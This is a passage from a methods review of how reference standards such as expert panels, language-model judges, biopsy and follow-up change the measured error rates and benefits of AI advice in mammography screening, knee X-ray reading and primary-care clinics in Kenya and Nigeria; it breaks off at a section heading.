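The formula assumes that the panel's errors are independent of the person's decision. This is often doubtful, because a tumour too faint for the reader to see may also be too faint for the panel. It is even more doubtful if the panel sees the AI's output, because the AI's failure to flag a tumour can then mislead both the reader and the panel.

Suppose a panel is perfect except that it is reassured when it sees that the AI flagged nothing. It overlooks 15 of the 30 problems that people missed but recognises all 20 that people caught, perhaps because those are easier to see. The panel therefore finds 35 problems, 15 of which people missed, and reports an omission error rate of 15/35, or 43%, when the true rate is 30/50, or 60%.

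Commission errors can go uncounted in the same way. If the panel sees the AI's flags and wrongly endorses half of the 98 false flags on which people acted, it will count 49 commission errors among 441 clear cases, or 11% instead of 20%. It will score the other 49 as correct decisions to follow good advice.

The two kinds of error may not cancel out. If the panel that overlooks 15 misses also has a specificity of 99%, it reports about 84%, because its false positives still affect the result more than the overlooked misses do. Researchers who know only that their panel is imperfect can't tell whether their omission error rate is too high or too low.

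### The same students under two reference standards

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, November 2026) directly tested how much the choice of reference standard matters. In this Hungarian study, 51 high-school students without medical training judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. They did this once with an AI and once without it, in random order and at least 28 days apart. With the AI, they recorded their own answer first, then saw the AI's verdict with a confidence score and a heat map before giving a final answer.

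The X-rays came from a public repository whose labels grade each knee from 0 to 4. Grade 0 means no osteoarthritis, grade 1 is doubtful, and grades 2 to 4 mean osteoarthritis. Of the 50 images chosen, half were labelled grade 0 and half were labelled grades 2 to 4. The researchers had trained the AI on other images from the same repository, and they chose the 50 so that it would be wrong about 15 of them.

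They then obtained a second reference standard. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists graded the images separately, without seeing the repository's labels, the AI's output, the students' answers or each other's grades. The set included ten extra images, chosen to add more doubtful knees, to discourage the graders from thinking only in terms of yes and no. When all three graders put an image on the same side of the yes-or-no cutoff, their verdict stood. The graders settled the rest in a consensus meeting.

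The panel graded 23 of the 50 images as doubtful. Of the 25 knees labelled healthy in the repository, the panel graded six as healthy, five as diseased and 14 as doubtful. Of the 25 labelled diseased, it graded 16 as diseased and nine as doubtful. Agreement among the three experts was low before they met, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.181 on the five grades and 0.381 on whether disease was present. But 84% of their grades were within one step of each other.

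Under the repository's labels, AI advice raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. Under the panel's verdicts, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% on the 27 images left after the doubtful ones were excluded, and the main analysis found no significant gain. Both panel-based scores are not far above the 77.8% that a student would have scored by calling all 27 knees diseased.

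Baltay and colleagues also counted the doubtful images once as healthy and once as diseased. The odds ratio in the table shows how much the AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer. The next column gives the share of all AI-assisted decisions in which the student accepted the AI's wrong verdict.

| Scoring | Images | Odds ratio | Wrong AI verdicts accepted | Type of error accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
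| Repository labels | 50 | 1.23 (p = 0.002) | 15.6% | Both |
| Panel, doubtful left out | 27 | 1.16 (p = 0.178) | 7.8% | All missed disease |
| Panel, doubtful as healthy | 50 | 1.02 (p = 0.841) | 13.9% | 70% false alarms |
| Panel, doubtful as diseased | 50 | 1.11 (p = 0.271) | 20.9% | All missed disease |

The last column matters most for counting omission and commission errors. The students appear prone to accepting missed disease under one rule and false alarms under another, even though their answers are the same in every row. Baltay and colleagues conclude that the rule for doubtful images produced this pattern, and do not treat it as a finding about the students.

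For accuracy, finding a significant gain under one standard and a non-significant one under the other doesn't show that the two gains differ significantly. The odds ratios of 1.23 and 1.16 are close, and 27 images provide less evidence than 50. A second test of the 27-image data did find a significant gain. The repository's own labels also gave a non-significant result on those 27 images, so leaving images out did more to remove the effect than relabelling them. The two rows that keep all 50 images and change only the labels provide stronger evidence, with the benefit shrinking to almost nothing in one and to about half in the other.

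Most of the original gain came from the images that the panel found doubtful. On these, students' agreement with the repository's labels rose by 7.7 percentage points after they saw the AI's answer, compared with 2.5 points on the others. Since the AI had learned from labels of the same kind, the students may have picked up the repository's conventions for borderline knees from it. The data don't support the idea that the AI had also learned the repository's mistakes. The AI agreed with the repository on 61% of the images where the panel did not, a lower rate than on the rest.

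Baltay and colleagues claim that conclusions about the students changed depending on which expert standard was used, the panel's or the repository's, and that neither has been shown to be right. The panel had poor agreement and gave higher grades than the repository on average, so it may have had a lower threshold for seeing disease.

### Language models as judges

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to do the grading. A model could, for instance, grade the diagnoses that doctors write with and without AI advice. Like a panel, the model has a sensitivity and a specificity. If researchers know both, they can estimate the true rate of correct diagnoses from the model's grades.

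The method dates from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on screening tests. If a share π of cases is truly positive, a judge will call a share p positive, where p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π). Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. In the paper's example, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If half of the answers are right, the judge reports 60%, and the correction brings this back to 50%. If more than 75% are right, the same judge reports too low a figure.

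Researchers must estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set of cases that people have also marked. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with this judge and a reported score of 30%, about 200 such cases would give a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. They also compare the corrected estimate with one based on the human marks alone. On a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate the more precise of the two.

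The correction can recover the omission error rate in the running example. The judge has the same error rates as the panel above and finds 138 problems among the 9,360 cases where the AI was silent, which the formula reduces to 50. Among the 9,247 of those cases that people also left alone, the judge finds 119 problems, which the formula reduces to 30. Dividing 30 by 50 gives the true omission error rate of 60%.

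But it does so only if the researchers know the specificity almost exactly. If they believe it is 98.8% when it is really 99%, they will calculate 9 omission errors among 29 problems, or 32%. If they believe it is 99.2%, they will get 71%. If they believe it is 98.5%, the estimated number of problems will be negative. Estimating the specificity to within 0.2 percentage points would take a calibration set of about 9,500 clear cases, as many as the whole study contains.

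Corrections for a judge's errors have failed in real evaluations. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate rested on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No correction can help in that case because there are no flags to adjust.

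The judge's error rates may also vary from one kind of case to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured the error rates of GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, then applied them to 65,704 pairs, which assumes that the rates are the same throughout. In a study of AI advice, this assumption matters most when comparing doctors who had an AI with those who did not. Doctors with an AI may write longer and more polished answers, and a judge swayed by polish would then pass more of their wrong answers.

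*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how a judge can look reliable overall and still distort a comparison. An automatic scorer combining fixed rules with a language model checked whether chatbots made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. It agreed with a second language model on 92% of answers. However, it wrongly marked down between 3% and 33% of acceptable answers, depending on how the question was put, though these figures come from small samples. In one comparison of two ways of asking, the scorer found a difference of 9.3 percentage points, while the second model found only 2.3 on the same cases. Neither judge's scores can be treated as ground truth, so the gap shows that the result depends on the judge, but not which judge is right.

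Using the same error rates to correct both sides of a comparison can increase the error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on biology questions with known answers. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the LLM judge was much worse at marking that model's answers. The judge's uncorrected verdicts put the better model 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened this to 33 points, with a confidence interval that clearly excluded the true difference. Estimating the error rates separately for each model avoided this confident wrong answer but gave an interval too wide to be useful. A newer method, which starts from the human marks and uses the judge only to refine them, got the direction right but overstated the gap.

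A study of AI advice would therefore need a separate calibration set for each group, which doubles the human marking. The human marks must also be independent of the judge. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed people the judge's verdict on the form where they entered their labels, and acknowledges that this pulls the labels towards the verdict. The judge's error rates then look lower than they are, so the correction removes too little of the bias.

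## Following cases over time to find what was missed

An expert panel can judge only the evidence already collected about a case, but researchers can also wait for more. If a radiologist misses a woman's tumour, it will often grow until she notices a lump and a doctor diagnoses it. For a set period, researchers can use cancer registries, return visits or phone calls to follow everyone whom readers cleared, and count these later diagnoses as misses. This gives them evidence even about double-negative cases, in which nobody had a reason to order a biopsy. Follow-up can last as little as 14 days, as in a study of AI advice in Kenyan clinics, or several years, as in cancer screening.

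### Interval cancers

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a negative screening and the next round. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that about 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, and gives three reasons why screening doesn't catch them. The tumour may have appeared after the screening and grown quickly, it may have been there but impossible to see on a mammogram, or the radiologist may have missed it.

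Radiologists can estimate how common each reason is by reviewing the old mammograms. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a Welsh review of 692 interval cancers, which classified 58% as true interval cancers, with nothing suspicious on the screening mammogram, and 18% as missed. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* reports that 13% were missed in a British cohort from 2026.

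The share of interval cancers classified as missed depends on how the reviewers work. In a Norwegian review, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, the radiologists had the later diagnostic images and knew where the biopsy had found the cancer, so hindsight may have led them to classify more cancers as missed. An Italian team avoided this by mixing the mammograms of 130 interval cancers with normal ones and not telling the reviewers which were which. It still classified 22% of the cancers as missed and 55% as true interval cancers.

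An interval cancer is not always a reader's error. A tumour that started growing after the screening shouldn't count as a miss, but registry data don't show whether a tumour was already there.

### How the length of follow-up changes the results

Follow-up produces two kinds of mistake. Some missed problems don't surface in time, so researchers count them as correct decisions. Some clear cases develop a new problem during the period, so researchers count them as misses. Together:

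observed misses = true misses × share that surface in the period + clear cases left alone × rate of new problems

In the running example, people with AI miss 45 problems and leave 9,609 clear cases alone. Suppose 70% of the missed problems surface during follow-up and 0.1% of the clear cases develop a new one. The researchers will then count about 41 misses (31.5 + 9.6). If biopsies confirm all 155 problems on which people acted, the measured sensitivity is 79.0%, close to the true 77.5%.

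This is luck. About 13 real misses stay hidden, and about 10 new problems take their place. The omission error rate comes out even closer, at 60.2% instead of 60%, although about nine of the 30 omission errors that the researchers count are new problems and nine real ones are missing. A different follow-up period would upset the balance:

| Follow-up | Misses that surface | New problems | Observed misses | Measured sensitivity | Measured omission error rate |
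|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30% | 0.02% | 15 | 91% | 35% |
| Medium | 70% | 0.1% | 41 | 79% | 60% |
| Long | 95% | 0.5% | 91 | 63% | 79% |
| True values | | | 45 | 77.5% | 60% |

Real studies show similar swings. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) followed up 257,671 mammograms from one Danish region for 24 months. Screening had found 1,479 cancers, and another 562 surfaced later, 170 in the first year and 392 after that. The radiologists' final decisions had a sensitivity of 74%. Based on the study's figures, the same decisions would have scored about 91% if follow-up had stopped after 12 months.

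*Historical Origins for the Overestimation of Mammographic Sensitivity* describes a steeper fall in DMIST, a trial comparing digital with film mammography. Sensitivity was 70% for digital and 66% for film with 12 months of follow-up, and 41% for both with 15 months. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, report that 81 of the trial's 335 cancers were found only in the additional follow-up. Counting those 81 as misses would lower digital's sensitivity from 70% to about 53%, so the three extra months can't explain the whole fall to 41%. The two sets of figures probably also differ in what they counted as a positive reading.

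The longest follow-up here comes from a British evaluation of Google's mammography AI by Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They counted every cancer found within 39 months, including 789 found at the next screening round three years later. The AI's sensitivity was 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader. When they counted only the 876 cancers found at the original screening, the AI's sensitivity was 91%. The 91% is too high because it leaves out every cancer that the original screening missed. The 54% is probably too low, since some of the next-round cancers can't have been visible three years earlier.

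Choosing a good period would require knowing what share of misses surface, which researchers rarely know. They can estimate it by giving a more sensitive test to people whom the ordinary test has cleared. *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening* describes DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI scans to women with extremely dense breasts and negative mammograms. In the first round, the scans found 16.5 cancers per 1,000. Women who had the scan had 0.8 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.1 among comparable women who did not. Finding 16.5 cancers therefore prevented about 4.3 interval cancers, which suggests that only about a quarter of these tumours would have surfaced before the next round two years later. Tumours that a mammogram can show may surface more often. But if only 25% of misses surfaced in the running example, the measured sensitivity would be 88%.

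Incomplete records hide more missed cancers. If a woman moves away and another hospital diagnoses her cancer, the researchers may count her as healthy. Kelly and colleagues found that local databases lacked some interval cancers, so they added known cases until each screening service matched its nationally reported rate. They also excluded women who had no later negative screening. This made them more certain about who was healthy, but it may have removed women who struggle to attend.

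### The MASAI trial

The largest test of AI advice to use this method is MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial whose final results appeared in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI, while in the other group software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas. The researchers counted interval cancers up to the next screening round, or for two years after a woman's last scheduled screening.

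The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection rates from a 2026 position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
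| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates come entirely from follow-up, which doesn't affect the detection rates. Sensitivity combines the two rates, and 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) gives the 80.5%. Specificity hardly depends on follow-up, because even a hundred undetected cancers among more than 50,000 healthy women wouldn't visibly change it.

Nobody biopsied the women whom the radiologists had cleared, so neither group's sensitivity is exactly right. The groups can still be compared, because random assignment gave them nearly the same amount of disease and the researchers followed both in the same way. Missed cancers should be about equally likely to surface in both groups, and new cancers should be about equally common. In the running example, the same medium follow-up would show about 52 misses for the unaided group instead of 60, and a sensitivity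 of 73.1% instead of 70%. The AI would still appear to help, but by 6 percentage points instead of the true 7.5.

New cancers also make the groups look more alike than they are, because no reader can detect a cancer that wasn't there at screening. MASAI's main aim was to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it. The trial met this aim: the rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. If new cancers made up 58% of MASAI's interval cancers, as in the Welsh review, an 18% rise in the total would mean about 43% more of the remaining ones, and the observed 12% fall would mean about 28% fewer. These figures are rough, but they show that a 20% margin on all interval cancers allows a larger percentage rise in those already present at screening.

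In *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026), Gommers and her colleagues are quoted acknowledging that the trial was too small to show that AI lowers the interval cancer rate. The trial also compares two ways of organising screening, one of which often used a single radiologist. Its interval cancer rate includes both cancers the AI flagged and cancers it didn't, so that rate is not an omission error rate.

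### Biopsy for some cases and follow-up for the rest

MASAI, like nearly all screening studies, had differential verification, meaning that the radiologist's decision determined how thoroughly each woman was checked for cancer. Recalled women had further tests and, if necessary, a biopsy, while the researchers simply followed the rest over time.

de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give an example from emergency care. Doctors can test for a broken elbow by asking the patient to straighten the arm. In a study of this test, patients who failed it were due to have an X-ray, and those who passed were due to get a phone call after 7 to 10 days. The researchers assumed that patients with no continuing trouble had no significant fracture. But 181 patients who had passed the test also had an X-ray, contrary to the protocol. When de Groot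 and colleagues used these patients to estimate what X-rays would have shown in everyone, the share of passing patients with no fracture fell below the 97% that the test needed to be useful. Their estimate assumes that those 181 were typical of everyone who passed.

Weak follow-up usually makes decisions look better than they are, because misses that are never found are left out of the calculation. In a model by Ringham and colleagues, a test detects 86% of cancers, but its measured sensitivity is 98% because only 10% of the cancers it misses are ever found. The model assumes no new cancers develop, which would lower the measured sensitivity.

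Follow-up isn't always the weaker standard, though. *Challenges in diagnostic accuracy studies in primary care* describes a study of bowel disease in children that followed those at low risk for a year because giving them an endoscopy would have been unethical. As symptoms get worse, follow-up may reveal a mild case that an immediate endoscopy would have missed.

The two standards may also define disease differently. De Groot and colleagues point out that a laboratory can find a few inflamed cells in an appendix that would have healed without surgery. Follow-up would classify that patient as healthy, which is arguably more useful. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of lung scans that raises the same question. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had their blood vessels X-rayed for clots, and the researchers followed the other 74 for a year. A small clot that dissolved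 unnoticed would have counted as disease in the first group but not in the second.

Differential verification is especially unfair when researchers run an AI on old cases and compare it with the original readers. In the Danish study, a tumour that only the radiologists noticed led to a biopsy and counted in their favour, but a tumour that only the AI flagged counted as a false positive unless it surfaced within 24 months. Elhakim and colleagues conclude that this probably favoured the radiologists. They may also have credited the AI with tumours it had not located, since they did not check whether it had marked the right place. Kelly and colleagues did check, and found that their AI flagged 25% of the later interval cancers but located the exact tumour in only 58% of those.

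Scoring a rejected flag has the same difficulty, because no biopsy follows it. In a Norwegian study, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, researchers selected mammograms with a high AI score but no cancer. They accepted that a woman had been healthy only after two more negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up. In the running example, though, the medium follow-up lowers the commission error rate only from 20% to 19.8%.

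### Disease that would never have surfaced

Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient. If a reader recalls a woman with such a tumour, a biopsy confirms cancer and the reader gets credit for finding it. If the reader doesn't recall her, the tumour does no harm and nobody records a miss.

Follow-up can make a group that finds more disease look more sensitive even when it is no better at finding dangerous disease, because harmless tumours are counted only for the group that finds them. Suppose two groups of readers each find 140 of 200 dangerous tumours, and all 60 of the tumours they miss surface later. One group also finds 40 harmless tumours, so its measured sensitivity is 180/240, or 75%. The other group's is 140/200, or 70%, because its patients had the same 40 harmless tumours but nobody found them. Counting the harmless tumours for both groups would give 75%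 and 58%, and excluding them for both would give 70% each.

In the Danish data, the radiologists' final decisions had a sensitivity of 100% for in-situ cancer, in which the abnormal cells have not spread into the surrounding tissue. They probably missed some cases, but in-situ cancer seldom causes symptoms, so a missed case would rarely have surfaced within two years.

Extra detection can raise sensitivity even when interval cancers don't become rarer. *Detection and interval cancer rates during the transition from screen-film to digital* covers 7.3 million Dutch screenings between 2004 and 2011. Cancers found at screening rose from 5.13 to 6.34 per 1,000, while the interval cancer rate stayed almost the same, at 2.16 and 2.13. Measured sensitivity rose from 70.0% to 74.4%. Detection of in-situ cancers increased most steeply, from 0.73 to 1.24 per 1,000. *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW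 transition from film to digital mammography* reports a similar pattern in Australia, where in-situ detection rose by about 70% and total detection by about 26%. The Dutch figures don't prove that the extra cancers were harmless, because breast cancer may have become more common over those years, in which case a steady interval cancer rate could hide an improvement.

MASAI avoids that uncertainty because it screened both groups over the same period, but part of its result has the same explanation. If the interval cancer rate had been 1.76 in both groups, sensitivity would still have risen from about 74% to 78%. Around two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from fewer interval cancers.

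The two kinds of cancer together total 7.95 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.76 without it. Because women were assigned at random, these totals should have been nearly equal if every cancer had been found. Chance may explain some of the gap of 1.2 per 1,000. The rest should reflect cancers that were present in the group without AI but still undetected when follow-up ended. If those cancers are slow-growing but dangerous, screening without AI missed more than the trial counted, and the true gain in sensitivity is larger than the measured one. If they are harmless, much of the measured gain is an artefact of counting them.

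Oke, Nicholson and Stevens (2018), in an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, define overdiagnosis as the detection by screening of a cancer that would otherwise never have come to light. Researchers can estimate it from the excess of cancers in the screened group, but they have no agreed method, and an early excess also includes cancers that screening found sooner. MASAI covered only one screening round. A second would help to separate overdiagnosis from earlier detection, because a group whose cancers were found sooner should have fewer left to find.

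The European position paper argues that MASAI's extra cancers reflect a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Early detection should find such cancers, but slow-growing tumours can have the same features. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for in-situ cancer. This doesn't rule out extra in-situ detection, because measured sensitivity for in-situ cancer will be close to 100% in any group if missed cases are rarely diagnosed later.

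Estimates of overdiagnosis rates give better support to the optimistic reading. Allegretto, in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*, reports a British estimate that 3.7% of cancers found at screening are overdiagnosed. In MASAI's AI group that would be about 0.2 per 1,000 women, far less than the gap of 1.2. Most of the extra cancers were therefore probably found early, unless the ones that AI adds are harmless much more often than average.

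Researchers can avoid much of this problem by counting bad outcomes among all the women in each group, instead of dividing the cancers found by the cancers known. Finding a harmless tumour doesn't improve this rate. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, that did this. The trial included 1,315 women with negative mammograms whom an AI had rated as high-risk, and compared those who had an MRI with those who did not. The researchers counted "early detection failures", meaning interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. Over 27 months, there were 4.8 per 1,000 women who had an MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 who did not. The difference is large, but if the groups were about equal in size, only about 20 women in the whole trial had such a cancer.

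## The same decisions scored from records, at the bedside and by outcomes

Three recent studies of language-model advice in African clinics each scored health workers' decisions in more than one way, and the scores often disagreed. In all three, a health worker typed notes and a plan into an electronic record, and an AI model commented on them. The studies counted all errors, regardless of what the AI had advised, so their figures are not omission or commission error rates.

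Two of the studies come from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi where clinical officers with three years of training see most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal as the officer fills in each part of the record. The third study comes from two clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

### Judged from the written record

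*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Penda gave a random half of the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. The researchers sent the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits to 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya. The doctors saw the patient's history, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan, but they didn't know which group a visit came from and had heard nothing about AI Consult. They rated each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

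After clinicians had a month to get used to the tool, the doctors rating the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without AI and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without AI and 49% with it. When GPT-4.1 rated the records under the same instructions, it found 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI.

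Two doctors rated 1,387 of the visits and often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with kappa ranging from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for investigations. But random disagreement can't easily explain the gain, because rating mistakes that are equally common in both groups tend to hide a difference, as they did in the running example.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the second Penda study, a trial with 9,691 patients that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Six Kenyan family physicians then reviewed 2,000 of the records. The physicians didn't know whether the officer had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. They were more likely to judge the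 AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate, with odds ratios of 1.74 for diagnosis and 1.71 for treatment.

### Judged by what happened to the patients

Neither Penda study found a clear benefit for patients. Penda calls patients eight days after a visit, and 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 38% of patients answered.

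Agweyu and colleagues followed their patients much more thoroughly and lost only about 1% to follow-up. Research assistants who didn't know the patient's group telephoned on days 3 and 14. Two members of the physician panel then independently reviewed a summary of each reported event, without seeing the AI's output or the patient's group. They decided whether the event met the definition of treatment failure and whether it was related to the original complaint. They discussed any disagreements, and a third member decided the cases they couldn't resolve.

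The definition of treatment failure included death, unplanned emergency care and returning with unresolved symptoms, as well as missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions. But the panel reviewed only reported events, so a wrong prescription that caused no noticeable trouble within two weeks would probably not have counted.

Treatment failed for 102 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 in the other group (2.0%), but after adjustment the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The direction changed because the adjustment accounted for the clinic and the clinical officer, and the groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the other group's, while Pipeline supplied 2% of the AI group's and 13% of the other group's. If the clinics with many AI patients also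 had more failures for other reasons, the raw comparison would be biased against the AI.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, but the AI group had eight more failures.

### Judged by doctors who examined the same patients

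In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had a doctor examine every patient whose care they scored. The study covered 660 visits to the clinics in Kano. A community health worker saw the patient and wrote a plan, then revised it after receiving the AI's comments. An on-site doctor next examined the patient independently and provided the treatment. Later, usually that evening or the next day, the doctor rated the health worker's original and revised plans in random order, without being told which was which.

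Each patient therefore served as their own comparison. A software fault initially put the unassisted plan first every time, so the researchers used only ratings from visits after the fix, which left 450 patients.

The health workers said the advice had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the on-site doctors found at least one error in about 64% of the plans written before the AI's advice, and the share was only 0.9 percentage points lower afterward, a difference that could easily be chance. Missing medicines became slightly less common, falling 2.5 points from 38%, but tests that the doctors considered useless became more common.

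One reason may be that the health workers couldn't tell good advice from bad. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the AI's recommendations by whether they would move the plan closer to the on-site doctor's or further from it. From their counts, health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have moved the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away.

Besides the on-site doctor's judgement, the researchers obtained laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia as another standard. They offered these tests to patients with symptoms in the relevant age and sex groups, whatever the health worker had planned. They counted patients without symptoms as negative. The table shows how many patients the health workers would have tested, excluding those with missing results.

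| Condition | Patients with it | Tests planned for them, before and after AI advice | Clear patients | Tests planned for them, before and after AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13, then 12 | 560 | 300, then 278 |
| Urinary infection | 15 | 2, then 3 | 339 | 25, then 38 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4, then 5 | 400 | 37, then 60 |

The AI's advice prevented some unnecessary malaria tests but added unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. It hardly changed how many sick patients would have been tested or the share of patients whose planned treatment didn't match their test results.

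The on-site doctors' own judgement was also fallible. Before they saw any results, they had planned tests for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia and 3 of the 15 with a urinary infection, so a health worker's plan that differs from the doctor's is not always worse. The doctors saw the extra results before they rated the health workers' plans, which should have corrected some of these oversights.

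### The same 59 patients, judged both ways

Differences between the Kenyan and Nigerian results could come from the staff, the patients or the AI's instructions as easily as from the method of scoring. Abaluck and colleagues removed those other sources of difference for 59 of their patients. Doctors from a university and its teaching hospital reviewed these patients' records, two to a case. The reviewers read both of the health worker's plans, the on-site doctor's notes and the test results, without knowing which plan the AI had influenced.

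| Effect of the AI's advice, in percentage points | Record reviewers | Examining doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Plans risking short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plans risking long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| How much more often the assisted plan was the less harmful one | +25.4 | −7.1 |

The record reviewers saw a clear improvement in every row, while none of the examining doctors' results was statistically significant. The gap between the two groups is less certain. If we treat their estimates as independent, the 12.2-point gap in the first row has a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 25. The 32.5-point gap in the last row has an interval from about 6 to 59, so it is less likely to be chance. Pairing the ratings by patient would estimate these gaps better.

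The choice of patients makes the gap harder to interpret. The researchers picked patients for whom the examining doctor had given the unassisted plan a high harm score, or had scored the two plans very differently. The examining doctors had therefore found errors in about 93% of these unassisted plans, while the record reviewers found errors in about 63%. Across all patients, the examining doctors found errors in 64% of unassisted plans. A plan with three errors still counts as wrong if the AI helps fix only one, so the examining doctors' error rate had less chance to fall.

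This can't explain the last row, which compares the two plans directly. But the researchers deliberately included both sharp improvements and sharp deteriorations, so the examining doctors' average in that row depends partly on how many of each are among the 59. The record reviewers' scores played no part in the selection.

The 59 patients therefore show that the two methods can give different answers, but not how much the answers would differ for ordinary patients. No human reviewer rated the records of all 450, but GPT-5 did. Its ratings showed only small, statistically insignificant reductions in harm, of 1.1 points in the short term and 2.0 in the long term. GPT-5 predicted short-term harm from 96% of the unassisted plans, which left little room for improvement, so its ratings are only weak evidence that reading a record doesn't automatically make AI-assisted plans look much better.

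### What the record leaves out

A health worker who never asks about chest pain won't write it down, and a reviewer may then approve a plan that is wrong for the patient. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared notes with recordings of 49 visits to American clinics for veterans, and most of the notes left out at least one aspect of the conversation. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 15 reports that checked records or other indirect evidence against direct observation, and found that the accuracy of records varied considerably between clinical actions.

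Poor notes can also make it impossible to tell whether a decision was right. In *Medical errors in primary care clinics*, a review of 1,753 records, the reviewers could not decide in 28% of cases whether a medication error had occurred. Korom and colleagues' reviewers had to give a rating from 1 to 5, so some ratings probably rest on guesses about what the officer had done but not written down.

Missing information is a less convincing explanation for the gap on the 59 Nigerian patients, because the record reviewers also had the on-site doctor's notes and could see symptoms the health worker had failed to record. They lacked only what the on-site doctor had noticed but not written down, such as how ill the patient looked or how likely the patient seemed to take a daily pill.

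Abaluck and colleagues tested whether poor notes had led to poor advice. They replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the on-site doctor's, kept the health worker's plan, and asked the AI for comments again. Recommendations about tests and medicines that would bring the plan closer to the doctor's rose from 0.86 to 0.98 per patient, and those that would move it further away fell from 0.92 to 0.83. Better information improved the advice only a little, but the doctor's notes may have been incomplete too, so this doesn't show how good the advice would be if the AI knew everything relevant.

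### Better notes or better decisions

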